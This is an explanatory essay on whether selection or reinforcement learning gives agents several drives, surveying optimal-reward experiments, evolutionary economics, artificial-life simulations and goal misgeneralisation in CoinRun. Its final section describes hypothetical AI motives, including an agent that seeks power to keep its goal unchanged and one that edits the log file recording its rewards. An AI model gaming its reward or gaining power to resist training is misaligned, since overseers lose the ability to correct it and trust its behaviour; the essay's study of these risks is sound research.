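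A bonus could offset limited sight and memory as well as limited foresight. In another version, the bird could plan ahead without limit, but it could see a worm only when it was on the same square and could not remember which corridors it had searched. Its model of the world predicted food where it had found food before, although a new worm never appeared where the bird had eaten the last one. Over 200,000 steps, a bird whose only reward was food ate fewer than two worms on average. A bird that moved at random ate about 1,200, and one with the best mixture of rewards ate about 14,900. That mixture gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. A bird that kept track of where the worm might be ate about 23,000 without a bonus.

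Sorg and colleagues also produced something like a fear of the dark. They put a dark room in the middle of the grid, where the bird could not tell two squares apart and so could not predict where its movements would take it. With food as its only reward, the bird kept going in and coming out on the same side. The best reward included a penalty for being in places where the bird's predictions had failed. With that reward, the bird went around the room and ate more than six times as many worms, nearly as many as the best bird that avoided the room. The same reward also worked well in a different world, where a large fan blew the bird off course. Because the tendency helped in more than one setting, it is more like a drive than a trick that suits a single maze.

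Sorg and colleagues conclude that designers should often give limited agents goals that differ from the designers' own, and that the right goals depend on the agents' limits. They also conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from such goals.

### Why selection might make people like steak

Economists have reached a similar conclusion. They usually describe people as maximising utility, a measure of how much they value each outcome. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked why, if evolution shaped utility, people value steak and sex for their own sake rather than only as means to having descendants.

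In their model, an agent decides whether to eat. Eating leads to reproductive success with probability p, and not eating leads to it with probability q. The agent does not know p or q. It has a signal about each and must use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Let δ be its estimate of the difference p − q. If success is worth 1 to the agent and the act of eating is worth y, the agent eats whenever

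y + δ > 0

The value of y that produces the most successes satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

When the agent cannot decide whether to eat, eating and not eating should actually be equally good on average. An agent that interprets its signals correctly meets this condition with y = 0, so it does not need to like food. In any other agent, liking food corrects a mistake in how it interprets its signals.

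In one of their examples, the agent knows p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Not eating succeeds one time in three, but the agent's signal about this is noise, also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. These figures imply that an agent that cares only about success succeeds 50% of the time. One that also likes eating, with y at its best value of 1/3, succeeds 52.5% of the time, and one that knew both probabilities would succeed 55.6% of the time. Liking eating therefore closes a little under half of the gap between the first agent and the fully informed one.

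A drive should therefore be strongest where the agent's own judgement is least informative, which need not be where the drive's object matters most. Courtship matters a great deal for reproduction, but Samuelson and Swinkels see no need for a separate liking for it if an animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. Their example of a strong drive is blinking. People can deliberately hold their eyes open for only a few seconds, and they are unlikely ever to have good evidence that it would be wise to continue.

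The model also accounts for temptation. Samuelson and Swinkels suppose that a hunter can judge the dangers of today's hunt fairly well but cannot judge the risk of a famine next year. Selection then favors a hunter who relies on beliefs to decide whether to hunt but feels a strong urge to eat a steak that is already there. Selection can create this urge by making an uneaten steak unpleasant to look at. The same food is then more tempting when it is in view, which is why some people put the cashews away before dinner.

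Samuelson and Swinkels argue, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that selection gives an agent drives instead of better beliefs because it can build in a taste far more easily than knowledge of nutrition. Learning from experience is also slow when offspring are the only reward. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studied agents that have to learn in unfamiliar conditions and found that a utility function based on expected offspring lets them adapt quickly. As Samuelson and Swinkels summarise that work, rewarding intermediate goals, such as certain nutrients, helps because the agent sees too few births in its life to learn from them.

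*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual that tries each option once and commits to whichever did better chooses A only two times in three. It can expect about 1.56 offspring from its choice, while an individual born with a preference for A can expect 1.67. The inborn preference draws on the results of many ancestors' lives.

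But selection cannot fix every choice in advance, because ancestors did not know where this year's food would be. Robson and Robalino compare evolution to a firm's owner and the individual to a manager who knows local conditions. The best arrangement combines inherited preferences about what is good with individual judgement about how to get it.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, come closest to deriving several drives from a single objective. An individual that knew everything relevant could value offspring alone. For one that lacks some of what its ancestors' history reveals, they prove that under certain conditions the following utility function always leads to the best choice:

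U = y + α₁(x₁, s) + α₂(x₂, s) + … + α_N(x_N, s)

Here y is the number of offspring, each x is the amount of one kind of action, such as eating, and s is the information built up over evolutionary time. Each kind of action has its own term in the function, so the individual would give up some expected offspring for more food, even though the function as a whole produces the most offspring. One condition of the proof is that doing more of one action never makes another less useful, but many real activities compete for an animal's time.

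All these models work out which preferences would be best and assume that selection produces them. Samuelson and Swinkels give a reason to expect this in their case, which is that selection can increase a taste for steak in small steps that each help. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore useful ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that taking those ideas seriously leads to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

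### Would a better planner have fewer drives?

If drives compensate for weak foresight, a capable planner may need fewer of them. In the ten-day example, the animal that can see ten days ahead gains nothing from liking food, and the bird that could plan eight steps ahead gained nothing from curiosity. But planning further only helps with problems caused by short foresight. The bird that could not see distant worms had unlimited foresight and still benefited enormously from curiosity, because its model of the world was wrong. To do without drives, a planner needs to understand its world as well as look far ahead.

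Animals may also keep drives they no longer need. Suppose that an animal already likes eating and that its descendants gradually become able to see all ten days ahead. The descendants would eat every day and have an expected 1.20 offspring whether or not they liked eating. Selection would therefore not favor losing the drive, which could persist long after it had stopped being useful.

The drive becomes harmful if the world changes. Suppose the food goes bad, so that eating now gives only a 70% chance of surviving the day, while idling still gives 80%. An animal that idles every day can expect 0.21 offspring, and one that eats every day can expect 0.06. A far-sighted animal's choice depends on how much it likes food. If a meal is worth less to it than about 0.027 offspring, it never eats. If a meal is worth more than 0.2 offspring, it eats every day, even though it knows that this lowers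 its expected number of offspring.

While the food was good, the strength of the drive made no difference for the animal with one day of foresight, because even a slight liking was enough to settle its choice. Selection would therefore have allowed both weak and strong drives. Whether better planning later overrides the drive could then depend on a strength that selection had never acted on.

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent that fully understands the world does strictly better if it values only descendants, because a liking for food sometimes leads it to eat when it shouldn't. Drives should therefore fade as understanding improves, if circumstances vary enough for the drives to mislead the agent and selection continues long enough to correct them.

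### One reward, many abilities

Satinder Singh, the first author of the hungry-thirsty experiment, later co-wrote "Reward is enough" with Silver and others. The paper's conjecture is about abilities, and an agent can have many abilities and only one terminal goal, so it doesn't contradict the idea that one objective is better served by several drives, though the title can seem to.

In the hungry-thirsty world, an agent with a hunger-only reward could, given enough time, learn to find water, remember where it is and return before thirst stops it from eating. All of these abilities serve the goal of eating. An agent with the best reward function has the same abilities but is also penalized for thirst. If the food disappeared for good, this second agent would still have a reason to drink, since being hungry and thirsty scores −0.05 and being hungry alone scores −0.01. The first agent's habit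 of drinking would fade with further learning, because drinking would no longer help it eat.

Evidence that one reward can produce many abilities is therefore not evidence that it produces many terminal goals. It may even suggest that they are less necessary, since an agent that can work out how to get water has less need for a separate reward for drinking. The optimal reward problem also has two processes, one that selects the reward function and one that learns from it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, so only the second process runs. Extra terminal goals could arise there only if training built them into the agent.

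The best-known reply to "Reward is enough", published by Peter Vamplew and colleagues in 2022, concerns a different point. They argued that a scalar reward, or single number, is not enough. They favour giving agents a separate reward for each objective, partly because such agents can adapt more easily when priorities change, and partly because the researchers think building powerful agents that maximise one number is unsafe.

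Hamidi and Deacon argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that a single reward cannot always represent a limit on risk. Suppose a day of foraging brings in 10 units of food with a 10% risk of death, staying at home brings neither food nor risk, and the animal can accept an average risk of 5%. It should forage on half of its days, chosen at random. A single reward could count food and subtract a penalty for risk. If the penalty for certain death is below 100 units of food, foraging every day scores best, and if it is above 100, never foraging does. At exactly 100, foraging half the time scores no better than foraging every day or never. Hamidi and Deacon also cite experiments by Dulberg and colleagues in which agents made up of several competing "selves" outperformed agents with one reward in complex, changing environments.

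This dispute is about how to express what an agent should do, and it does not settle how many terminal goals training will produce. The best reward in the hungry-thirsty experiment was a single number in every situation, but it still gave the agent a reason to avoid thirst as well as hunger.

The recent article *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* reviews rewards that an agent can compute from its own experience and finds that each has typical ways of failing. For example, an agent that seeks empowerment, or influence over what it will sense next, may settle in a small area where it can easily reach many different states. The article suggests that complementary rewards could offset one another's weaknesses, and that limited energy could push agents out of such areas. It proposes experiments to test this but reports no results.

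Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, considers agents that choose their own goals. Such an agent could cheat by deciding that everything is rewarding, though an animal that enjoyed being eaten would not live long. Gershman proposes that the agent choose goals by expected prediction error, which is how much better things are likely to go than the agent currently predicts:

U = V − V̂

V is the value the agent would obtain by pursuing a goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that value. If V̂ is 0.2 and V is 0.8, the goal's appeal is 0.6, the difference between them. Once the agent has learned the true value, the appeal falls to zero and the agent moves on, much as people lose interest in a maze they have solved. Such an agent could pursue thousands of goals over its life, but few of them would be drives, meaning lasting tendencies. The attraction to doing better than expected does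 last, and Gershman builds it into the agent.

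## Do drives appear when simulated creatures evolve without a reward?

Simulated evolution can test whether selection produces the drives that would benefit a limited agent. Programmers build a world in which creatures copy themselves with small errors, then let it run. Reproduction is still the base objective, but nobody scores the creatures or gives them goals.

### From self-copying programs to inherited goals

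In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world in which short programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory and competed for space and processor time. Ray started it with one program of 80 instructions. Mutation soon produced parasites about half as long, which had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Later it produced hosts that resisted them. A parasite in Tierra behaves in a way that serves its reproduction, which is emergence in the weakest of the three senses. But it has nothing like the homing robot's response to a low battery, so calling this a drive would be a stretch. Avida, a similar system from a few years later, also let experimenters give extra processor time to programs that performed simple calculations.

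David Ackley and Michael Littman (1991) built simulated creatures that could evolve something closer to a drive. The creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each inherited two small neural networks: an action network that controlled its moves, and an evaluation network that turned what it sensed into a number rating how good its situation was. Only the action network changed during the creature's life. Moves that raised the evaluation became more likely, and moves that lowered it became less likely, so the inherited evaluation network determined what the creature would learn to pursue.

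*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) recounts two effects that Ackley and Littman reported from runs of more than three million steps. One was the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that creatures at first have to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually becomes innate. The other was shielding, in which a faulty evaluation network did little harm to creatures that behaved well from birth, so selection stopped correcting the fault. A creature's inherited sense of what is good can therefore drift away from what helps it, as long as its innate behaviour keeps the error from doing much harm.

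The original results are hard to assess because Ackley and Littman published neither their code nor any statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world and ran each type of creature 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps per run. Populations that both learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps on average, and those that only learned lasted 1,015. Populations that only evolved lasted 837 steps, slightly less than the 864 steps for creatures that wandered at random. Evolution therefore added only about 60 steps to the survival of populations that could learn. But these runs were more than a thousand times shorter than the ones in which Ackley and Littman saw the Baldwin effect and shielding, so they provide little evidence about which goals evolve in the long run.

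Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, pointed to another weakness. Ackley and Littman's evaluation network received the creature's health and energy as inputs, and these two quantities determined which creatures reproduced and which died. The network only had to evolve to rate more of each as better. Batali and Grundy asked whether creatures could evolve a sense of good and bad from signals that did not reveal what determined reproduction and death.

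Each world had sixteen situations and four actions. Each situation added −1, 0 or 1 to a creature's fitness, but the creature saw only the situation's number in binary, not its fitness value. Learning reliably improved performance in only one of the three worlds tested. When the creatures evolved a useful evaluation network, it tracked fitness fairly well but with systematic distortions, which often improved behaviour. For example, overrating a neutral situation could help if good ones tended to follow it. The work on optimal rewards would predict this pattern, but here it evolved without a researcher searching through the options.

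However, a creature can inherit a network that trains it without inheriting a sense of what is good. In *Evolving Self-Taught Neural Networks*, Le (2019) evolved simulated foragers in which one inherited network trained another during life. On a map where the food lay away from the direction the creatures first faced, those that could not learn ate nothing, while those with the inherited teaching network found the food. This network supplied target outputs for turning left, turning right or going straight on, and contained no separate judgement that food was good, although Le describes the creatures as intrinsically motivated. Le also selected parents by how much food they had eaten, so evolution still followed a score chosen by the experimenter.

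In all of these experiments except Tierra and Avida, the researchers built the component that did the evaluating or teaching, and evolution supplied its settings. Those experiments therefore don't show whether drives would appear if researchers didn't build such a component.

### A world with three needs

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) removed both the score and the evaluation network. Their agents live on a grid of land and water and need water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies are made of. Every action uses up some water and energy. The spent water returns to the landscape and flows downhill, while the spent energy disappears and new energy slowly grows on loose biomass. The total amount of biomass never changes. An agent can reproduce only after gathering enough spare biomass, and when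 it dies, everything it carries falls on its square.

At each step an agent can rest, turn, move forward, eat one of the three resources, attack or reproduce. If it runs out of a resource, its health is quickly destroyed, and it eventually dies of old age. It always senses its own age, health and stores, and whatever is on its own square. Bejjani and colleagues also gave some populations a compass, and some a view of the 7 × 7 block of squares around the agent.

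A neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters controls each agent. It has no memory, so each action depends only on the current sensor readings. A child receives a copy of its single parent's network with a small random change to every weight. The agents do not learn during their lives, so a population's behaviour can change only through births and deaths. Most runs lasted 2 million steps unless the population died out first. The largest worlds had more than a million squares and over 60,000 agents, and a run took 10 to 14 hours on one graphics processor. That is a tiny amount of computation compared with the history of life on Earth.

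The first experiment simulated a beach, with water on one side and dry land on the other. In one run where the agents had no compass, every agent that started on land died within 5,000 steps, while those in the water multiplied. Occasionally an agent strayed ashore, failed to find its way back and died, leaving its biomass on land. By 50,000 steps these deaths had nearly doubled the loose biomass there. The water could no longer support many agents, and the last agent died at about 185,000 steps.

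A population with a compass began in the same way. But at around 150,000 steps, some agents started to walk inland, eat the biomass that earlier generations had left there, and return to the water. By 200,000 steps, they had cleared the beach. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and count it as present once the loose biomass on land has dropped at least 10% below its peak. They ran four populations of each kind in worlds of five sizes.

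| World size (squares) | Starting agents | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

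Four runs is a small sample, so Bejjani and colleagues added 192 more in two of the world sizes. At any given moment, a population that had not yet started mining was about six times as likely to start in a 512 × 512 world as in a 128 × 128 world. Having a compass made starting about 35 times as likely. Populations in the smaller world died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the larger one.

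A large world might do better only because it is equivalent to many small worlds, which gives mining more chances to appear. To test this, Bejjani and colleagues compared 4 large worlds with 16 medium and 64 small ones, keeping the total area and the total number of starting agents the same for each group. With a compass, mining appeared in all 4 large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the small worlds, where many populations died out. The number of agents a world could feed mattered more than the number it started with. In a world of fixed size, the starting number made little difference, because populations that began with anywhere from 128 to 8,192 agents soon approached the same level.

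### Sight and attack

In the second experiment, Bejjani and colleagues covered the map with water and let the agents attack. An attack killed every agent in the 3 × 3 block of squares in front of the attacker, which could then eat what its victims had carried. All the populations had a compass, but only some could see.

| World size (squares) | Average population, sighted | Average population, blind | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, blind |
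|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Sight raised the average population by about 29% in the smallest of these worlds and nearly tripled it in the largest. The sighted agents foraged more efficiently. In the 512 × 512 world, they spent 26% of their actions moving and 53% eating, while the blind agents spent 42% moving and 40% eating. A view of 3 × 3 squares helped much less than one of 7 × 7, and a 9 × 9 view was no better than 7 × 7, perhaps because an agent without memory can do little with distant details.

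The evidence for hunting is more mixed. In the largest world, attacks made up 1.5% of sighted agents' actions and 6.5% of blind agents', but sighted agents killed three times as often per attack. In the smallest world, blind agents killed slightly more often per attack. Bejjani and colleagues noticed that blind agents sometimes crowded together, so that an attack in any direction was likely to hit another agent. A high kill rate can therefore come from crowding as well as from aim. How aggressive the agents became also depended on how much they gained by attacking. When the damage per attack was halved in the 256 × 256 world, the sighted populations that evolved attacked less, killed less often per attack, and spent more time foraging.

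### Do these agents have drives?

Bejjani and colleagues built the needs into this world. They wrote the rules that make an agent die without water, and they chose three resources to make survival harder than it would be with a single food. The behaviour that meets those needs evolved without anyone specifying it. The result supports the view that a process with reproduction as its only criterion can produce several distinct tendencies, but it also fits the suspicion that the variety of tendencies comes from the variety of circumstances, since agents in a world with one resource would have less to respond to.

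Going back to water when dry is at least a response that serves a need, and it may also be a drive in the limited sense that applies to the homing robot. An agent can sense its own water level but cannot remember how far it has walked, so its water level is the most likely cue for turning back. This is an inference, because Bejjani and colleagues detected the trips from the biomass left on land and by watching the runs, and did not analyse what inside the network makes an agent turn back.

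The other landscapes suggest that the tendency may be narrow. Compass-equipped populations in 512 × 512 worlds learned to mine in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only two of four around a lake and three of four beside a channel. Bejjani and colleagues think this is because walking straight east or straight west on the island and the isthmus always leads to water eventually, while no such rule works for the lake or the channel. If that is right, the agents may have evolved something like "when dry, walk east", which uses a direction as a proxy for water. A drive for water should also work where water lies to the west. Moving agents that had evolved on one landscape to another, with mutation switched off, would show whether they had a drive for water or only a rule about direction.

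A network without memory has little capacity to represent a goal. It could contain a fixed preference for squares with water, but it cannot hold a plan or remember a destination that its sensors no longer detect. The test in which the behaviour stops helping would not show whether the agent has such a goal, because an agent that neither remembers nor learns cannot find out that water has become useless. These experiments therefore show that tendencies to meet needs can evolve without a reward, but they cannot show that an agent came to want water for its own sake despite being able to learn that water had become useless.

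### Rewards that change over generations

Agents that learn can find new ways to pursue a goal, which makes it easier to separate what they seek from how they seek it. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) simulated creatures called Ents that eat plants, mate, and live for at most about 200 simulated seconds. Ents use reinforcement learning during their lives, and the rewards they learn from can change from one generation to the next.

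Bailey chose the first rewards by hand. An Ent received 0.3 for each unit of food, 1 for each child, −1 for dying early and 0.3 for each coin it picked up. Coins gave the Ents no benefit and used up their time and energy. Each Ent also inherited from its mother an expected total for each kind of reward by a given age. When an Ent became a mother, Bailey's method compared her totals with the expected ones. If she had collected more reward from coins than expected, her child's reward for each coin was slightly higher than hers, and if she had collected less, it was slightly lower. The same rule applied to every reward except pain, which stayed fixed.

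This differs from natural selection in two ways. Mothers pass on changes that come from their own experience, which is closer to cultural than genetic inheritance. And all the Ents share one neural network, trained on all their rewards together, so an Ent with a high reward for coins slightly influences how the whole population behaves rather than developing a stronger taste for coins itself. Bailey compares the process to a majority vote. Selection occurs because Ents that waste less time have more children, and so more votes.

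Ents with a fixed habit of collecting coins could survive a supply of 30 every ten seconds, but 50 or more always wiped them out. In the main experiment, Bailey gradually raised the supply from 10 to well over 100. None of the 80 populations with fixed rewards survived, even though the Ents in half of them kept learning. Learning could make these Ents better at collecting coins, but it couldn't lower the reward they got for doing so. When the rewards could change, about four populations in five survived. Their reward for coins fell from 0.3 to 0.03 or 0.04, while the rewards for food and children stayed close to their starting values.

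Bailey then changed the coins so that picking one up gave an Ent energy and a better chance of reproducing, and called them vitamins. The reward for them rose to 1, the highest value the program allowed, and the reward for eating fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and to 0.04 with weak ones. The Ents came to live largely on vitamins instead of food, and their rewards changed to match. If the vitamins suddenly ran out, a population with so little reward for eating might starve before its rewards could change again. Something similar happened when Bailey turned the coins into strong poison and increased the supply quickly. None of the 12 populations survived, although three-quarters did when the poison was weaker and the increase slower.

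The rewards diverged from what helped the Ents survive, but only to a limited extent. The reward for ordinary coins never quite reached zero, and the Ents went on picking up a few. In some runs the Ents' bodies could evolve too, and when the supply of coins grew slowly, most of those populations survived. The Ents became smaller and shorter-lived and had children at a much lower body weight. The population grew to the largest size in any of the experiments and eventually collected almost every coin. Collecting coins was pointless, but it persisted because the Ents had evolved to be able to survive while doing it.

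The Ents' coin collecting resembles a terminal goal more closely than anything in Bejjani and colleagues' world, because coins were rewarding in themselves and the Ents kept collecting them without any benefit. But Bailey had put that reward there. In another experiment, the Ents had never met coins, and the reward for collecting them started at 0.001. It stayed near zero when useless coins appeared, and rose to 1 when vitamins appeared instead. The process could strengthen a useful reward that was almost absent, and it could fail to remove a useless one, but it did not create a useless one. It also could not invent a new kind of reward, because Bailey's program fixed the list from the beginning. Bailey discusses letting agents recognise new things worth rewarding but leaves that to later work.

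### Rewarding agents for copies of their genes

If evolution has to adjust rewards slowly, and sometimes leaves them misdirected, a programmer could skip that step and reward agents for evolutionary success itself. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, did this. At each step, an agent i that is still alive receives

r = Σ k(gᵢ, gⱼ)

where the sum runs over all living agents j, including i itself, and k is the fraction of genes that i and j share. An agent with two living children that each carry half of its genes, and no other relatives, receives 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will be alive afterwards, with copies in the distant future counting for less.

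The first world contained five families. Members of each family carried the same single gene, so they gave full weight to each other and none to outsiders. Agents gathered food, had children once they had stored enough, and could kill others to take half of their food. They could see the age, health, food and kinship of nearby agents.

Behaviour changed in four stages during training. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. In the second stage they became better at finding food, so they had more children, met more relatives and killed more of them. In the third stage they learned to recognise their kin and spare them, and average lifespans reached their peak. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their food to agents that could still have children. The population grew, although lifespans became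 shorter.

An independent drive to survive would have made the old agents resist dying. Instead, they acted as if survival were an instrumental goal, giving it up when their death did more for their genes. This reading is more plausible here than for Bejjani and colleagues' agents because these agents were trained with a form of Q-learning, in which each agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated future reward. Still, the agents had learned those estimates over many lives, and once training ended, a network would repeat the sacrifice even in a world where dying had become useless.

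The experiment therefore produced family loyalty and self-sacrifice from one reward, without any sign of several terminal goals. The result may not carry over to animals. Abrantes and colleagues point out that such a reward has to come from outside the agent and is possible only in a simulation. No animal can count the living copies of its genes. The agents also did not evolve in the strict sense, because their genes never mutated and all of their behavior was learned rather than inherited.

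### Why artificial evolution runs out of novelty

If drives need long histories to develop, simulations have a further problem, because they tend to produce a burst of new behaviour and then little more. Artificial life researchers have observed this since the 1990s. In 1998, Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard compared simulated worlds with the fossil record and found that only the fossils showed new, lasting adaptations accumulating without an apparent limit. Alastair Channon later reported a simulation that passed their test, so the pattern may have exceptions, but nobody has yet seen simple foragers in a simulation evolve into anything like an octopus.

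One proposed cause of stalled evolution is that the creatures stop facing new problems. Once a population can handle its surroundings, most changes make it worse. Bailey argues that the Ents faced little pressure to evolve because conditions were mostly stable, the plants did not evolve and there was only one species. Rivals that keep improving could help, since each side's advances create new problems for the other, as Tierra's parasites did for their hosts.

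A second limit is the design of the creatures. Genes can change an animal's senses, limbs and way of learning, but Abrantes and colleagues consider that much freedom infeasible in a simulation. Bejjani and colleagues' agents could not evolve memory, nor could they evolve eyes or a compass, because the experimenters decided which populations had those two senses. However long such a simulation runs, its creatures can develop only the behaviour that their fixed senses and actions allow.

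Population size also matters. In a small population, a useful mutation can disappear by chance, and one successful family can replace all the others before any of them evolves something better. Bejjani and colleagues argue that in a larger world more mutations occur and each successful variant takes longer to spread, so more alternatives survive. One of their tests fits this explanation. All the populations with the smallest networks died out on a 256 × 256 beach, as did half of those with the largest, but both kinds mined reliably on a 512 × 512 beach.

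Aaron Walsman, who led the study, told the Kempner Institute that a larger population is also less likely to be wiped out early, so interesting behaviour has time to establish itself. His team is now working to spread a single world across many processors. He does not know whether a virtual octopus or bird would need an enormous world or only a well-designed one.

So far, larger worlds have made the same discoveries more reliable but have not produced an unending series of new ones. In the compass run on the beach, the agents cleared the land by 200,000 steps, and the population then stayed largely stable for the remaining 1.8 million. On the largest beach, biomass later built up again in places, and groups of agents started mining it again, a skill their population had already discovered.

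## Do drives appear in neural networks trained on a reward?

The simulated creatures that evolved without a score changed only because some reproduced and others died. Most AI agents don't develop this way, so any drive they have must come from training on their reward or from what they learned before that training.

### How a reward strengthens a tendency

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s takes an action a and receives a reward R. Training then changes the network's parameters θ:

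θ ← θ + ηR∇log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave that action, and η is again the step size. A positive reward strengthens whatever inside the network led to the action. The network doesn't need to represent the reward, much as a squirrel can hoard nuts without knowing that hoarding helped its ancestors survive the winter.

A small example shows how this process can install the wrong goal. Suppose an agent steps right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and otherwise steps left, where

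z = u + vc

The number u is a tendency to go right, and v is a tendency to go towards a coin. The signal c from a coin detector is 1 when it detects a coin on the right, −1 when it detects one on the left, and 0 when it misses the coin. Both tendencies start at zero. During training the coin is always on the right, only steps to the right are rewarded, and the detector detects the coin half the time. Every rewarded step increases u, and it increases v by the same amount only if the detector has detected the coin. Once the detector has missed the coin on a rewarded step, v is therefore smaller than u. If the coin now appears on the left and the detector detects it, z = u − v is positive, so the agent will walk away from the coin more often than not.

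More training on the same levels would make this worse, because the difference between u and v would keep growing. Adding levels with the coin on the left would correct it, since a rewarded step to the left weakens u and strengthens v.

### Motives that fit the same training

The behavioural selection model, a framework from 2025 for predicting AI motivations, applies this reasoning to whole motives. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of many internal patterns, each of which gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A causal graph shows which motives would gain most. For an agent that learns to write code, a simple version is:

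actions → tests passed and rating received → reward → influence on later behaviour → long-run results

A second network, called a reward model, rates each answer, and the reward is that rating plus the number of tests passed. The network being trained can earn the maximum reward with any of three quite different kinds of motive.

| What the agent wants | Why this earns full reward in training | What it may do afterwards |
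|---|---|---|
| Reward itself | It aims at exactly what training reinforces | Keep doing what would have earned reward, although its behaviour is hard to predict where nothing is graded |
| A long-term result that requires it to keep its influence | It earns reward so that training leaves its goal alone | Try to gain power |
| Several narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing raters | Together they cover everything the reward measures | Depends on the particular mixture |

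The mixture is the closest to an animal's set of drives. To earn full reward, it also has to include drives that score well where the reward is flawed. An agent that wants to pass only the correct tests, or to do what its developers intended, will lose points whenever a test is faulty.

Training might produce a mixture of drives, because habits tied to one context are quick to apply, and developers may use so few kinds of reward function that one motive for each is enough. But an agent with only narrow motives may have none that applies in an unfamiliar training environment, while an agent that wants reward can work out what to do there. Training would then strengthen the more general motive. If so, varied training would tend to replace a collection of drives with a single one, whereas varied circumstances may have given animals many drives.

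The graph also shows that a motive's success can depend on the agent's abilities. An agent that wants a high number in the log file where rewards are recorded does well as long as it can raise that number only by doing its tasks. Once it can edit the file without changing the reward used in training, the motive stops helping it.

The model does not predict that training will reach any of these ideal motives. The order of events matters, because if training penalises a trick early, the agent may never try it again, even if a subtler version would be rewarded. The model also leaves out how a capable agent might change its own motives by reflecting on them.

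Forecasters who accept much of this reasoning still disagree. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) considers a hypothetical AI that can do a research engineer's work. It might acquire curiosity, a drive for resources and an aversion to repetition, because all three help in many environments. If it had learned from thousands of video games, it might also keep a drive to raise any score counter it sees. Kokotajlo and two other forecasters gave probabilities of 50%, 80% and 50% that proxies or widely useful goals would feature prominently in its behaviour. For reward itself, they gave 50%, 5% and 20%. One of Kokotajlo's arguments against reward is that few people are devoted to their own reinforcement, with drug addicts perhaps the closest case.

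### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The coin example simplifies a real experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned points. A computer generated the levels, so the agents could not simply memorise a route, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

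An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent scores poorly in the new setting, but its path τ is easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal than as the output of an arbitrary fixed program:

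p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The first probability averages over possible goals and the second over possible programs. This definition concerns behaviour, so it doesn't require the network to contain an explicit goal. Such a goal would be hard to identify in CoinRun, because the network's two parts learned different proxies. The part that chose actions learned to move right, while the part that estimated future reward learned to value a location.

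As in the small example, more varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to go after coins anywhere.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position during training made the corner an imperfect guide, but the agent still relied on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. Kokotajlo describes a similar network that first headed for the top right and went after the cheese only after getting there. That network had two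 goals, and its position determined which one it pursued.

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. At test time it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and the way it learned.

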